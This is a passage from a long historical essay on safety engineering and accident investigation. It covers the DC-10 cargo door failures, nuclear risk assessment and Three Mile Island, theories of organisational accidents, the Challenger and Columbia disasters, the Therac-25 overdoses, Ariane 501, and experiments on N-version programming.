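An electric actuator on the rear cargo door drove four latches over rollers on the sill. If the latches travelled all the way, their linkage passed its centre point and pressure on the door could not push them open. If they stopped short, the load passed back through the actuator to the bolts that held it. Closing an outside handle then moved a lockpin behind each latch, shut a small vent door and turned off a warning light in the cockpit. The handle was an interlock, since it was not supposed to close unless the pins were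 in place.

On 12 June 1972 a cargo agent at Detroit could not close the cargo door handle on American Airlines Flight 96, so he forced it shut with his knee. This left the vent door crooked. He showed a mechanic, who let the aircraft leave. At about 11,750 feet, near Windsor in Ontario, the cargo door blew out. Air left the cargo hold faster than it could leave the cabin above, and the pressure difference broke the floor between them. Cables to the tail and the rear engine ran through the floor beams, so the crew lost the rudder and most of their pitch control. They landed back at Detroit, with eleven people slightly hurt.

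The NTSB's *American Airlines, Inc. McDonnell Douglas DC-10-10, N103AA, Near Windsor, Ontario, Canada* (1973) reports that the door latches were about three-sixteenths of an inch short of fully closed. The cockpit voice recording survived. The flight data recorder confirmed the altitude at which the door opened, but most of its later readings were useless because of how it had been installed.

McDonnell Douglas had already received warnings. During a factory pressure test in 1970, a cargo door had burst open and the floor had collapsed. Three airlines had since reported that the electric actuators sometimes failed to drive the latches. On 30 May 1972, thirteen days before the Windsor incident, the company issued a service bulletin recommending heavier wiring for the actuators. It described the problem as a source of flight delays and left the change optional. American had not yet installed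 the new wiring when the incident occurred.

The Windsor accident showed that the lock could look closed when it was not, and that the floor could damage the controls if it collapsed. The board sent the FAA a recommendation for each fault, asking for a lock that nobody could physically close unless the pins were engaged, and for vents that would equalize the pressure above and below the floor.

The FAA could have issued an airworthiness directive, a legally binding order to repair every aircraft of a type, and its regional staff had begun work on one. Instead, its head, John Shaffer, made what *DC-10 Case* calls a "gentleman's agreement" with McDonnell Douglas. The company would fix the door through service bulletins to DC-10 owners and so avoid publicity that might have helped its competitor, Lockheed. The FAA also told the board that complete venting of the cabin floor might not be feasible.

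Two weeks after Windsor, Dan Applegate, who led door engineering at the subcontractor Convair, wrote to his managers that he expected DC-10s to be lost unless the design changed. Convair did not pass the warning on. *DC-10 Case* attributes this to a contract clause that managers felt restricted them, while Design News' *Designed for Disaster* reports that they assumed McDonnell Douglas already knew. Both explanations may be true.

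McDonnell Douglas's remedies included a small window for ground staff to check a lockpin, and a plate to stop anyone forcing the handle. The aircraft that Turkish Airlines flew from Paris on 3 March 1974 had left the production line three months after the bulletins, according to Design News. It had the window but not the plate, although factory records indicated that workers had fitted the plate. Nobody at Orly airport used the window to check the pins.

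The latch actuator had extended only 277.5 of its 297 millimetres, according to *DC10, en-route, Paris France, 1974*. The lockpins were out of adjustment, and so was the switch for the warning light, which went out too early. About ten minutes after take-off, the door came off. The part of the floor that gave way at Windsor had no seats on it, but this time passengers were sitting there. The floor collapsed further, and the crew lost control. All 346 people aboard died, according to Aviation Safety Network's *Accident McDonnell Douglas DC-10-10 TC-JAV, Sunday 3 March 1974*. The aircraft had made 1,537 flights.

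The FAA then made changes to the door compulsory, and in 1975 it ordered makers of wide-bodied aircraft to deal with the floors as well. A directive in 1972 might not have prevented the crash, because it could have required the same weak repair, and a factory could still have falsely recorded the work as done. But it would have set a deadline and made clear to every airline that the door was a safety issue. The informal agreement gave the FAA no comparable way to find out whether a particular aircraft was safe.

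### Why the NTSB has independence but no power to order

When the NTSB wrote to the FAA about the DC-10, both belonged to the Department of Transportation. Congress had created the board in 1967 to reach its own findings, but the board relied on the department for administrative support while criticizing the department's agencies. The Independent Safety Board Act of 1974 removed the board from the department in April 1975. Congress declared that no federal agency could do this work properly unless it was "totally separate and independent" from the others.

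The act gave the board no power to order repairs. Regulators kept that power, and they have to weigh what a rule would cost and whether airlines can carry it out. The division also keeps the board from having to judge its own rules after a crash. Congress required the Secretary of Transportation to answer each recommendation within 90 days and give reasons for any refusal. The FAA can still refuse, so the board's influence depends on publicity and the quality of its evidence. The DC-10 is the best argument against this arrangement, because the board had identified both faults and proposed repairs for both twenty months before 346 people died.

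### Confidential reports of near misses

Unlike the Windsor incident, most near misses leave no wreckage and are easy to overlook. On 1 December 1974 a controller cleared TWA Flight 514 for its approach to Dulles airport, outside Washington. The crew took this to mean that they could descend at once to 1,800 feet, and they flew into a ridge in Virginia. All 92 people aboard died. About six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misread the same procedure and narrowly missed the same ridge. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached TWA.

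The FAA opened a national reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were wary of admitting mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no such power, took over collecting the reports. The FAA pays for the resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System, which is open to pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew.

People filing a report write their name and contact details on a strip at the top of the form. NASA's analysts read the report, call the person if anything is unclear, then stamp the strip and return it as proof of filing. They remove other identifying details before the report enters a database anyone can search, and they alert the FAA and others to urgent hazards.

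FAA rules forbid the agency to use these reports to punish anyone, except where they concern accidents or crimes. NASA passes those reports on with the names attached, accidents to the NTSB and crimes to the Department of Justice. The FAA may also learn of a violation from another source, such as radar, and open a case. It can then still record the violation, but it will waive the fine or suspension if the reporter meets four conditions:

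- The violation was inadvertent.
- It involved no crime or accident and did not call the person's competence into question.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- The person sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of learning about it.

The database cannot show how often incidents happen, because people choose whether to report them. A rise in reports about one airport may mean that it has become more dangerous or only that people are more willing to report. A report also does not oblige anyone to act on it. Before the 2025 collision over Washington, the authorities already held records of many close calls there.

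### Whether the guilty escape

Critics object that if investigators refuse to assign blame and regulators waive penalties, people who kill through carelessness may escape the consequences. The DC-10 case strengthens this objection because officials chose an informal agreement, managers kept a written warning to themselves, and a manufacturer's records showed work that nobody had done. Calling these actions "contributing factors" can seem evasive.

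The usual reply is that other institutions handle blame. Under Annex 13, courts and regulators can pursue the same accident, provided they do so separately from the safety investigation. US law keeps the NTSB's reports out of civil suits for damages, but families can still sue and gather their own evidence. After the Paris crash, families did both, and their lawsuits brought Applegate's memorandum to public attention. This suggests that engineers can also learn from proceedings that assign blame, since a lawsuit can force the release of documents that nobody would volunteer.

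Separating investigation from prosecution matters most for witnesses who could be punished for what they reveal. The cargo agent at Detroit told investigators that he had used his knee, which showed them that a person could force the lock. Prosecuting him would not have changed the latch on any other DC-10, and if he had expected it, he might have kept quiet. The board would then have had to infer from bent metal that the lock could be forced.

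A drawback of this arrangement is that a pilot who makes a negligent mistake and reports it in time may keep flying without a suspension, and the public will probably never learn the pilot's name. The aviation community accepts this because the same report may warn the next crew, as United's report could have warned TWA's crew.

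## Redundancy, calculated risk and causes inside organisations, 1975 to 2003

Unlike air crash investigators, who have wreckage to study and thousands of safe flights to compare it with, nuclear engineers in the early 1970s had to judge the risk of an accident that had never happened. Commercial reactors in the United States had run for about 200 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year) without melting their fuel, which was too little experience to tell whether a meltdown would come once in a thousand reactor-years or once in a million.

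The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, had already tried to calculate the answer. In the mid-1960s, a contractor estimated the yearly chance of a catastrophic accident at between one in a hundred million and one in ten thousand trillion, according to *WASH-1400* (Bartel, 2016), a history of the AEC's later and larger study. The lower figure implies that a reactor would have one such accident in about 700,000 times the age of the universe. The AEC attributed the error to common-cause failures, which nobody knew how to estimate. It did not publish the work, partly because the same study produced alarming estimates of the damage an accident could do.

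### Fault trees and the Reactor Safety Study

In 1972 the AEC recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to try again. Wellock's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* describes how he proposed to combine fault trees, which engineers had developed for missiles and aircraft, with faster computers and growing operating records. Rasmussen warned the AEC that the results might be inaccurate for lack of data. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over regulation from the AEC in January 1975, published the results that October as the *Reactor Safety Study*, better known by its document number, WASH-1400. It was the first full probabilistic risk assessment of nuclear power plants. Such an assessment identifies what can go wrong and estimates how likely it is and what the consequences would be.

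Analysts start with an event tree. Suppose a cooling pipe breaks. The tree branches on whether the emergency cooling works, and again on whether the containment building around the reactor holds. Each path is a possible accident.

To find the probability at a branch, analysts use a fault tree, which starts with the failure and works back to its causes. Suppose emergency cooling fails if the water tank is empty, the power is out, or both pumps fail. Suppose also that each of the first two happens once in 10,000 demands, and that each pump fails once in 1,000. The analyst multiplies the pumps' probabilities, because both must fail, and gets one in a million. Any of the three causes is enough, so the analyst then adds their probabilities and gets about one in 5,000. If pipes break once in 1,000 reactor-years, a break with no emergency cooling happens about once in five million reactor-years.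 The tree also shows that better pumps would be a waste of money, because the pumps account for only half a per cent of the cooling failures.

This method let Rasmussen's team estimate how often a whole system would fail even though none ever had. They put the chance of a core melt at one in 20,000 per reactor per year, or one in 200 per year for the hundred reactors the United States expected to have by 1980. They thought most meltdowns would kill nobody outside the plant. In the executive summary they compared a person's yearly risk of dying in a reactor accident, one in five billion, with the risk from lightning, one in two million. They estimated that the probabilities could be off by a factor of five in either direction.

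Critics objected mainly to that confidence. After a complaint from Congress, the NRC asked a panel under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the work. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, but concluded that the error bounds were "greatly understated". The data were thin, some of the statistics were wrong, and the treatment of common-cause failures was inadequate. No one could prove that the trees included every important accident. The panel still considered the method sound and wanted the NRC to use it more, although one member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that it could ever show with much confidence that meltdowns were very rare.

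The electricity industry disagreed with the Lewis Committee about the Reactor Safety Study's risk estimates. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* concluded that the estimates could be too low by less than a factor of four at most, and were more likely too high. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary. *The Reactor Safety Study*, a short NRC history by Thomas Wellock, quotes an official who remembered the decision's "chilling effect" on staff who used the study's method.

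### Why a third backup adds little

The arithmetic of common-cause failure explains much of the panel's concern. If two safety channels each fail once in 1,000 demands, and their failures are independent, both fail together once in a million demands. But if a tenth of each channel's failures come from something that stops both, such as a mechanic misadjusting two pumps on the same morning, both fail together about once in 10,000 demands.

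Engineers write p for the chance that one channel fails and β for the fraction of failures with a shared cause. For n identical channels, the chance that all fail together is approximately:

βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

The first term does not contain n, so adding channels cannot reduce it.

| Identical channels | All fail, if independent | All fail, if a tenth of failures share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
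| 2 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 9,920 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

The third channel prevents fewer than one in a hundred of the remaining failures, although a designer who assumed that the channels fail independently would expect it to make the system a thousand times more reliable. Cutting β from a tenth to a hundredth would make the two-channel system about nine times more reliable. Designers can do that by buying the pumps from different makers, putting them in separate rooms and having different crews maintain them.

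The formula assumes that a shared cause always stops every channel. In practice a shared cause sometimes stops two pumps but not the third, and engineers have more elaborate models for such cases. Estimating β is harder, because joint failures are too rare to provide much data. For software faults in copies of one program, β is close to one.

### The Browns Ferry fire

On 22 March 1975, seven months after the AEC circulated a draft of Rasmussen's study, a worker at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks. According to NRC's *The Browns Ferry Nuclear Plant Fire of 1975*, the flame ignited a polyurethane seal where cables passed through a wall. The fire spread along the cables below the control room that two reactors shared. It disabled all emergency core cooling for Unit 1 and most of it for Unit 2, as Lochbaum (2016) recounts in *Nuclear Plant Accidents*.

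The reactors had backup systems, but the cables for a system and its backup could burn in the same fire. Rules already required such cables to be kept apart, and Lewis and colleagues found that the plant had violated them. After five and a half hours, operators lost control of the last four of Unit 1's eleven relief valves, which they needed to keep the pressure low. The only pump still supplying water belonged to the control rod system and was too small to do so for long. Workers restored the valves in time, and the panel credited the staff's improvisation with saving the reactor.

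Those four valves had failed together because they shared one air tank, which ran empty. In the final version of the study, Rasmussen's team treated the timing of the failure as random and calculated a 63 per cent probability that the valves would have failed earlier. A probability is useful only if the analyst knows how the part fails. Lewis and colleagues pointed out that, by the team's reasoning, a car that has just gone 250 miles on a full tank has a 15 per cent chance of going 500 miles on the next tank.

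The panel also noted that nobody reading WASH-1400 would have identified fire as an important cause of accidents. It recommended dealing directly with events that can disable many systems at once, such as fires, floods and earthquakes, instead of trying to trace every combination of failures that might follow.

The NRC had set up a review group soon after the fire. In *Recommendations Related to Browns Ferry Fire*, Collins, Levine and colleagues (1976) warned against requiring every plant to make every change they suggested. The group was not independent. Its chairman, Stephen Hanauer, had recruited Rasmussen, and Saul Levine had managed the study's daily work. Two years later the Lewis panel was still asking for an impartial body to examine the fire.

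In 1980 the NRC addressed the class of fault with rules that required plants to keep the cables of backup systems at least 20 feet apart or protect them with fire barriers and other fire protection, according to NEI Magazine. About two decades later, NRC inspectors found that many reactors still did not comply, as the Union of Concerned Scientists reports in *Fission Stories #98*. The Union has long campaigned for stricter nuclear safety, but here it relied on the regulator's inspections.

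### Three Mile Island

In a pressurised water reactor, water under high pressure carries heat from the core to steam generators, where it boils a separate supply of water. The steam drives the turbine. A tank called the pressuriser keeps the reactor's water from boiling. If the pressure rises too far, a relief valve on top of the tank opens.

On 24 September 1977, at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, the water supply to the steam generators failed and the relief valve stuck open. Cooling water escaped, but the pressuriser gauge rose, so the operators thought the reactor had too much water and turned off the emergency pumps. After about twenty minutes they realised that the relief valve was open, and they closed another valve behind it. The reactor had been running at only 9 per cent power, which gave them time. Derivan, the supervisor on duty, recalls the event in *TMI Operators Took Actions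 They Were Trained to Take*.

Engineers at Babcock & Wilcox, the company that had designed the reactor, saw the danger. On 1 November Joe Kelly proposed new instructions for operators, but the department in charge of training replied that the Davis-Besse crew had acted correctly, according to Devanney, in *A Little Background*. In February 1978 Bert Dunn, who was in charge of emergency cooling analysis, sent a stronger warning. The company had not passed it on to customers when a similar reactor lost its water supply at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979:

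1. At about 4 a.m. the pumps feeding the steam generators stopped. The reactor shut down within seconds, but radioactive decay went on heating the fuel.
2. The relief valve opened, as it should have, and then failed to close. A light in the control room went out, which the operators took to mean that the valve had shut. The light showed only that the signal holding it open had stopped.
3. Backup pumps started, but someone had left the valves in their pipes closed. The operators found this after eight minutes.
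4. Emergency pumps began forcing water into the reactor. Steam forming there pushed water up into the pressuriser, and the gauge rose. The operators' training had taught them never to let that tank fill, so they cut the flow of emergency water.
5. The main cooling pumps began to shake because they were moving steam as well as water. The operators turned them off in two steps, at 5.13 and 5.41. With no water circulating, the core boiled dry.
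6. At 6.22 the operators closed the valve behind the relief valve, which stopped the leak, but the fuel was already badly damaged.

About half the core melted, though little radioactivity reached the public. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island attributed the accident to "human, institutional, and mechanical failures" in its *Report Of The President's Commission* (1979). The commission held that operators had turned a minor incident into an accident, but that deficient training had left them unprepared. They had no gauge that measured the water in the reactor itself. Relief valves had already stuck open nine times at Babcock & Wilcox plants, and the company had not told its customers. Dunn's warning, given thirteen months earlier, could have prevented the accident if anyone had acted on it.

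The accident revived probabilistic risk assessment. Rasmussen's team had identified small leaks and human error as important causes of meltdowns, and in September 1978 the Lewis panel had complained that the NRC's priorities did not reflect this. The accident involved both causes, but it is weaker evidence about the team's numbers. It makes the estimate of one meltdown per 20,000 reactor-years look too low but does not disprove it. If US reactors had run for 500 reactor-years by the time it happened, that rate gave a 2.5 per cent chance of at least one meltdown, and the top of the team's stated range gave about 12 per cent.

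### Repairs after Three Mile Island

The NRC required plants to show operators the actual position of the relief valves and how close the reactor's water was to boiling. Engineers redesigned control panels and added displays that gathered the most important readings in one place. Under new procedures, crews were to respond to symptoms, such as falling pressure, before identifying the accident. At Three Mile Island, the crew had misdiagnosed the accident and followed the procedure for that diagnosis. Companies also built simulators that matched their own control rooms, where crews could practise handling several faults at once.

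The electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979 to share warnings between plants. Its staff analyse reports of events, send out the important ones and later check whether plants have acted on them. Teams that include people from other companies inspect and grade each plant. The institute keeps the grades from the public, but chief executives see how the grades compare, and an insurer takes them into account. Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), attributes the system's force to the companies' fear that an accident at any plant would ruin them all. Secrecy encourages frankness but makes it hard for outsiders to judge how well INPO works, whereas anyone can search NASA's database of aviation reports.

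### Theories of accidents in organisations

The sociologist Charles Perrow, who had advised the President's Commission, doubted that such repairs would be enough. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he predicted that any system that is both complex and tightly coupled will eventually have a serious accident, however well people run it. He called such accidents normal. In a complex system, small failures can combine in ways that nobody planned for and operators cannot follow. In a tightly coupled system, one step follows another so fast that nobody can stop and think. Extra safety devices may not help, because each adds more possible interactions within the system. Perrow recommended simpler designs with more slack, and proposed abandoning nuclear power and nuclear weapons.

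Perrow's terms are hard to measure, so a critic can always dispute whether a system is complex enough for the theory to apply. No commercial reactor in the United States has had a meltdown since Three Mile Island in 1979, although reactors at Chernobyl and Fukushima have.

In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin at Berkeley studied organisations that seemed to contradict Perrow's argument, including aircraft carriers and air traffic control. On a carrier's deck, crews land jets a minute or so apart among fuel and bombs. The researchers found that people trained constantly, checked each other's work and were praised for reporting their own mistakes. In a crisis, authority passed to whoever knew most, whatever their rank. On this view, good organisation can keep serious accidents extremely rare, and the remedy is to build these habits. But the Berkeley group chose organisations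 already known for reliability, so they could not tell how often others with the same habits have accidents.

Scott Sagan, a political scientist, tested both views on the US nuclear weapons system in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). The system had strict discipline, generous budgets and no record of an accidental nuclear explosion, so it should have suited the Berkeley theory. But Sagan found a series of near misses in declassified records. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned this alarm into the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer drove onto the runway flashing his lights to stop them.

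In that case a safety device had created the danger, as Perrow predicted. Sagan also found that commanders often hid or explained away such events, which limits the learning on which the Berkeley group's argument depended. He concluded that the evidence favoured Perrow. Defenders of the Berkeley group's view can answer that no accidental war followed and that an alert officer stopped the fighters. Near misses show that the hazard was real, but not how close it came to causing an accident.

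James Reason, a British psychologist, was more interested in where to look for the causes of accidents than in whether accidents are inevitable. In *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997) he pictured a system's defences as slices of Swiss cheese. Some holes are mistakes by people at the controls, and others come from decisions that managers and designers made years earlier, such as a small training budget or a misleading indicator light. An accident happens when the holes line up. Because people will always make mistakes, Reason recommends finding and closing the older holes before an accident. The model is easy to apply after an accident, when an analyst can always draw holes where the failures were. It can also mislead anyone who assumes that the defences are independent, since a single fire at Browns Ferry damaged several at once.

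Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objected to describing accidents as chains of failures. Her alternative, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), published in 2004, treats safety as a control problem. A controller, which may be a person, a program or a government agency, receives feedback and sends commands based on its model of the system's state. Harm can follow if a necessary command is missing, or if a command is dangerous in itself, comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops too soon or lasts too long.

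The operators at Three Mile Island believed that the valve was closed and that there was too much water, so cutting the emergency flow made sense to them. Under Leveson's model, accidents can therefore happen even when every part works to its specification. The remedy is to state the limits that the system must never cross and to give each controller, including managers and regulators, the authority and feedback to enforce them. This kind of analysis takes a lot of work, and because it yields no probability, a manager cannot use it to decide which of fifty weaknesses to fix first. Researchers have since applied it to software and AI.

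### Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Each booster rocket was built in segments, and two rubber rings sealed each joint. At ignition the pressure bent the joint slightly open, and the rings had to spring into the gap. Cold rubber springs back slowly. The temperature at launch was about 36 degrees Fahrenheit, and hot gas got past both rings. The second ring was the backup for the first, but the cold and the bending affected both. NASA had stopped classifying the joint as redundant in 1982 but kept flying the shuttle under a waiver.

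The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against flying below 53 degrees, the temperature of the coldest launch so far. NASA managers challenged them, and Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers. Both sides had looked mainly at flights with damaged rings, which had taken place in both warm and cold weather. In its 1986 report, the presidential commission under William Rogers also considered the undamaged flights. Rings were damaged on three of the twenty flights at 66 degrees or above, and on all four at 63 or below.

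Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, found that NASA managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about one in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it closer to one in 100. According to Bartel, NASA had tried fault trees in the 1960s but backed away from them because the numbers were so uncertain. By the end of the shuttle Columbia's last flight, NASA had lost two shuttles in 113 flights.

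The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent years on the records of the decision, expecting to find that managers had knowingly broken rules to keep to a schedule. *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) instead describes a slower process, which she calls the normalisation of deviance. The design did not allow for gas damage to the rings, but it occurred in 1981. Engineers studied the damage, concluded that the ring still had a margin and approved the next flight. When worse damage occurred, they compared it with what they had already accepted. Each step followed the rules and looked reasonable. Vaughan predicts that an organisation will drift towards an accident without anyone deciding to take a great risk, and that replacing the managers will not stop it. The organisation has to change how it treats warnings and what proof it requires before accepting them.

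Vaughan may judge the managers too leniently. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, warned his superiors in writing that the joint could cause a catastrophe and kill people, so not everyone had come to see the damage as normal.

### Columbia

The loss of the shuttle Columbia was a second test of Vaughan's explanation. On 16 January 2003 a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the shuttle's left wing. On 1 February hot gas entered the wing as Columbia returned through the atmosphere, and all seven crew members died. The original requirements did not allow the tank to shed foam that could damage the shuttle, yet foam had come off on more than 80 per cent of the flights for which NASA had pictures. After each safe return, managers had more reason to treat the foam loss as a maintenance problem.

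While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked for pictures of the wing from military satellites or telescopes. Managers did not pursue the requests and relied partly on a computer model that engineers had calibrated with pieces of debris hundreds of times smaller than the foam that had hit the wing. In July 2003, investigators fired a block of foam at a wing panel and knocked a hole in it about 16 inches across.

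The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported in August 2003 that NASA's culture had contributed as much to the accident as the foam. It found that NASA had not corrected the institutional failures behind Challenger. Managers again took past success as proof of safety and made engineers prove that the shuttle was unsafe, when the programme should have had to prove that it was safe. The Rogers commission had asked for an independent safety office, and NASA had created one at headquarters, but safety staff still depended on the shuttle programme for money. The board recommended a separate technical authority with its own budget and sole power to grant waivers.

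The resemblance between the two accidents is good evidence for Vaughan's theory, which she published seven years before Columbia was lost. The board's endorsement adds less, because she helped write its chapter comparing the accidents. Her theory is also easier to apply after an accident than before one. Shuttles came back with many unexpected kinds of wear, most of which never hurt anyone, and the theory gives no way to tell in advance which kinds will.

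Perrow's theory explains less here. Both accidents had a fairly simple physical cause that engineers had seen many times, and Perrow himself did not count Challenger as a normal accident. Reason's model fits if the slices are not independent. NASA had several levels of review, but each relied on the same engineering judgement that earlier damage had been acceptable. The board used the high-reliability research to guide its proposals for fixing NASA, and cited the US Navy's nuclear reactor programme as a model. The technical authority it proposed is also close to what Leveson recommends, since it would have had the power to enforce a limit and demand the missing pictures.

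The next shuttle, Discovery, flew in July 2005. NASA had removed the foam from the place where Columbia's piece came off, but left a similar ramp of foam elsewhere on the tank. During the launch, a piece weighing about a pound broke off that ramp and missed the shuttle. NASA did not launch another shuttle for a year.

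## Software faults and inputs nobody foresaw, 1985 to the 2010s

Software does not wear out as rubber rings and foam do, but an input the programmer did not expect can activate a fault that has been there from the start. Still, in the 1980s some manufacturers began to replace mechanical safety devices with software, either to save money or because they trusted software more.

### The Therac-25 overdoses

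Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave six patients massive overdoses. Leveson and Turner reconstructed the case from lawsuits and government files in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993). The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), belonged to the Canadian government and had installed eleven machines.

The Therac-25 could treat shallow tumours with electrons or deeper ones with X-rays. To produce X-rays, it fired an electron beam about 100 times as strong as the one used for electron treatment at a metal target, and a cone-shaped filter absorbed much of the output and evened it out. A turntable moved the target and filter into place. The turntable's second position held magnets that spread the weaker beam for electron treatment, and its third held a mirror and a light for positioning the patient. If the strong beam came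 on without the target and filter in its path, it could deliver a lethal dose in less than a second.

The older Therac-20 had circuits and mechanical interlocks that kept the beam off in that state, whatever the computer did. AECL left many of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software, which a single programmer had developed from an earlier machine's code. In its 1983 safety analysis, AECL excluded programming faults, arguing that testing had reduced them. It still put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in a hundred billion, without justifying the number.

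| Overdose | Place | AECL's response |
|---|---|---|
| June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | Told the hospital that the fault its physicist suspected was impossible |
| July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | Blamed a position switch and changed the switch system |
| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | Told the hospital that the machine could not have caused the injury |
| March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | Suggested an electrical problem at the hospital |
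| April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | Confirmed a software fault and asked hospitals to disable a key |
| January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | Found another software fault and agreed to add hardware interlocks |

A typical single treatment is about 200 rads. The patient at Marietta probably received between 15,000 and 20,000 rads from the Therac-25, and lost her breast and the use of her arm. At Hamilton, the machine stopped after five seconds and displayed "no dose", so the operator pressed the key to proceed, and repeated this each time it stopped. AECL's engineers could not reproduce the failure. They guessed that a switch had given the wrong position for the turntable, changed the system so that one faulty switch could not cause the computer to register the wrong position, and claimed that this made the machine at least 100,000 times safer.

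A consultant hired by the Hamilton clinic recommended a separate sensor for the turntable, and the Canadian regulator asked for one in November 1985. AECL did not agree to fit it until after the sixth overdose. In the meantime, a patient at the Yakima hospital developed a striped burn, and the staff wrongly ruled out the machine as the cause, partly because AECL had said it was now much safer.

At Tyler, the operator typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron, then moved the cursor up and corrected it. The program was already setting the machine's magnets for X-rays, which took about eight seconds, and for most of that time it did not check for corrections. Another part of the program registered the change and moved the turntable to the electron position, so the strong beam came on with no target in its path. The beam overwhelmed the dose sensors, which gave a low reading. The screen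 showed "Malfunction 54", which the hospital's manuals did not explain. The operator was used to frequent stoppages, so she pressed the key to proceed, and the patient received a second dose.

AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day and found nothing. Four days after it returned to service, the same operator made the same correction for another patient. Both men died. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with her until they could produce the malfunction at will, and found that it depended on how fast she typed. AECL's engineers could reproduce the failure only after he explained this to them.

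AECL then asked hospitals to take the cap off the up-arrow key and tape over the contacts. This blocked one route to the hazard, but the sixth overdose came by another. The program checked the turntable only when a counter held a number other than zero. It added one to the counter on every pass, but the counter could not go above 255, so every 256th pass returned it to zero. An operator at Yakima pressed a button at that moment, the program skipped the check, and the beam came on with only the turntable's mirror in its path.

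The Therac-20 contained the same software fault as the Therac-25 at Tyler. At a training centre in Chicago, fuses blew whenever new students started using a Therac-20 and edited their entries in unusual ways. Nobody was hurt, because the machine's interlocks kept the beam off. This is strong evidence that the Therac-25's lack of those interlocks mattered more than any single coding error.

AECL's final plan, in July 1987, corrected the known faults, made more than twenty other software changes and added the turntable sensor. It also added a circuit, independent of the software, that would stop the beam after a single excessive pulse, whichever part of the program was at fault. An official of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote that the agency could not be certain it had found every software problem, but was confident that the new safety features would prevent a catastrophe.

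Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that nobody officially investigated the accidents. Hospitals had no duty to report them to the FDA, and AECL told Yakima and Tyler that it knew of no similar cases. Leveson and Turner could not establish which faults caused the first three overdoses, although Hamilton's closely resembles the second Yakima overdose.

### Ariane 5 flight 501

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course about 37 seconds into its flight sequence, broke up and exploded. The European Space Agency and the French space agency set up an independent inquiry, which took about five weeks. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to a calculation the rocket did not need.

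Two identical units measured Ariane 5's orientation and movement. One guided the flight and the other ran as a backup. Their software, almost unchanged from Ariane 4, included a routine that aligned the sensors before launch. On Ariane 4 this routine kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that controllers could quickly restart a countdown that had stopped in its last seconds. They had used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and did not need the feature, but its engineers kept it, presumably because they did not want to change software that worked.

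The routine converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed into a 16-bit whole number, which cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed faster than Ariane 4, and the number became too large. Engineers had found seven variables that could cause such an error and protected four. They left the other three unprotected to limit processor load, reasoning that the values could not grow that large. Nobody checked this reasoning against Ariane 5's planned flight path, which the project's partners had agreed to leave out of the unit's specification.

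When the conversion failed, the backup unit shut itself down, as its specification required. The active unit did the same in the next processing cycle, within about 72 milliseconds. It then sent diagnostic data to the main computer, which treated it as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limits.

On Ariane 501, the shutdown response, which makes sense when a chip burns out, turned off two healthy computers because both ran the same faulty program. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board recommended that sensors keep sending their best estimate, that no function run in flight unless it is needed, and that the complete system be tested with realistic data. In 1992 the project had dropped a plan to include the real computers in simulated flights. According to the board, feeding one of them the accelerations expected on Ariane 5 would have revealed the failure on the ground.

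Ariane 4's good record had made the software look safe, as years of treatments had for the code AECL reused. In both cases, something outside the program had kept the fault harmless: Ariane 4's slower climb and the Therac-20's interlocks.

### Do separately written programs fail separately?

Two copies of a program can fail together, so one remedy is to have different people write each one. The computers can run all the versions and take a majority vote, an approach called N-version programming. Airbus used two programs to control the wing flaps of the A310, and Swedish railways used two to control signals around Gothenburg.

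The expected benefit depended on separate programs failing independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification, each to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the work. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before entering the experiment, and then ran on a million more. Knight and Leveson compared the answers with those of another, heavily tested program.

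Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst gave correct results more than 99 per cent of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If they had failed independently at their individual rates, this would have happened on only about 126 tests. Eight programs failed together on two of the tests.

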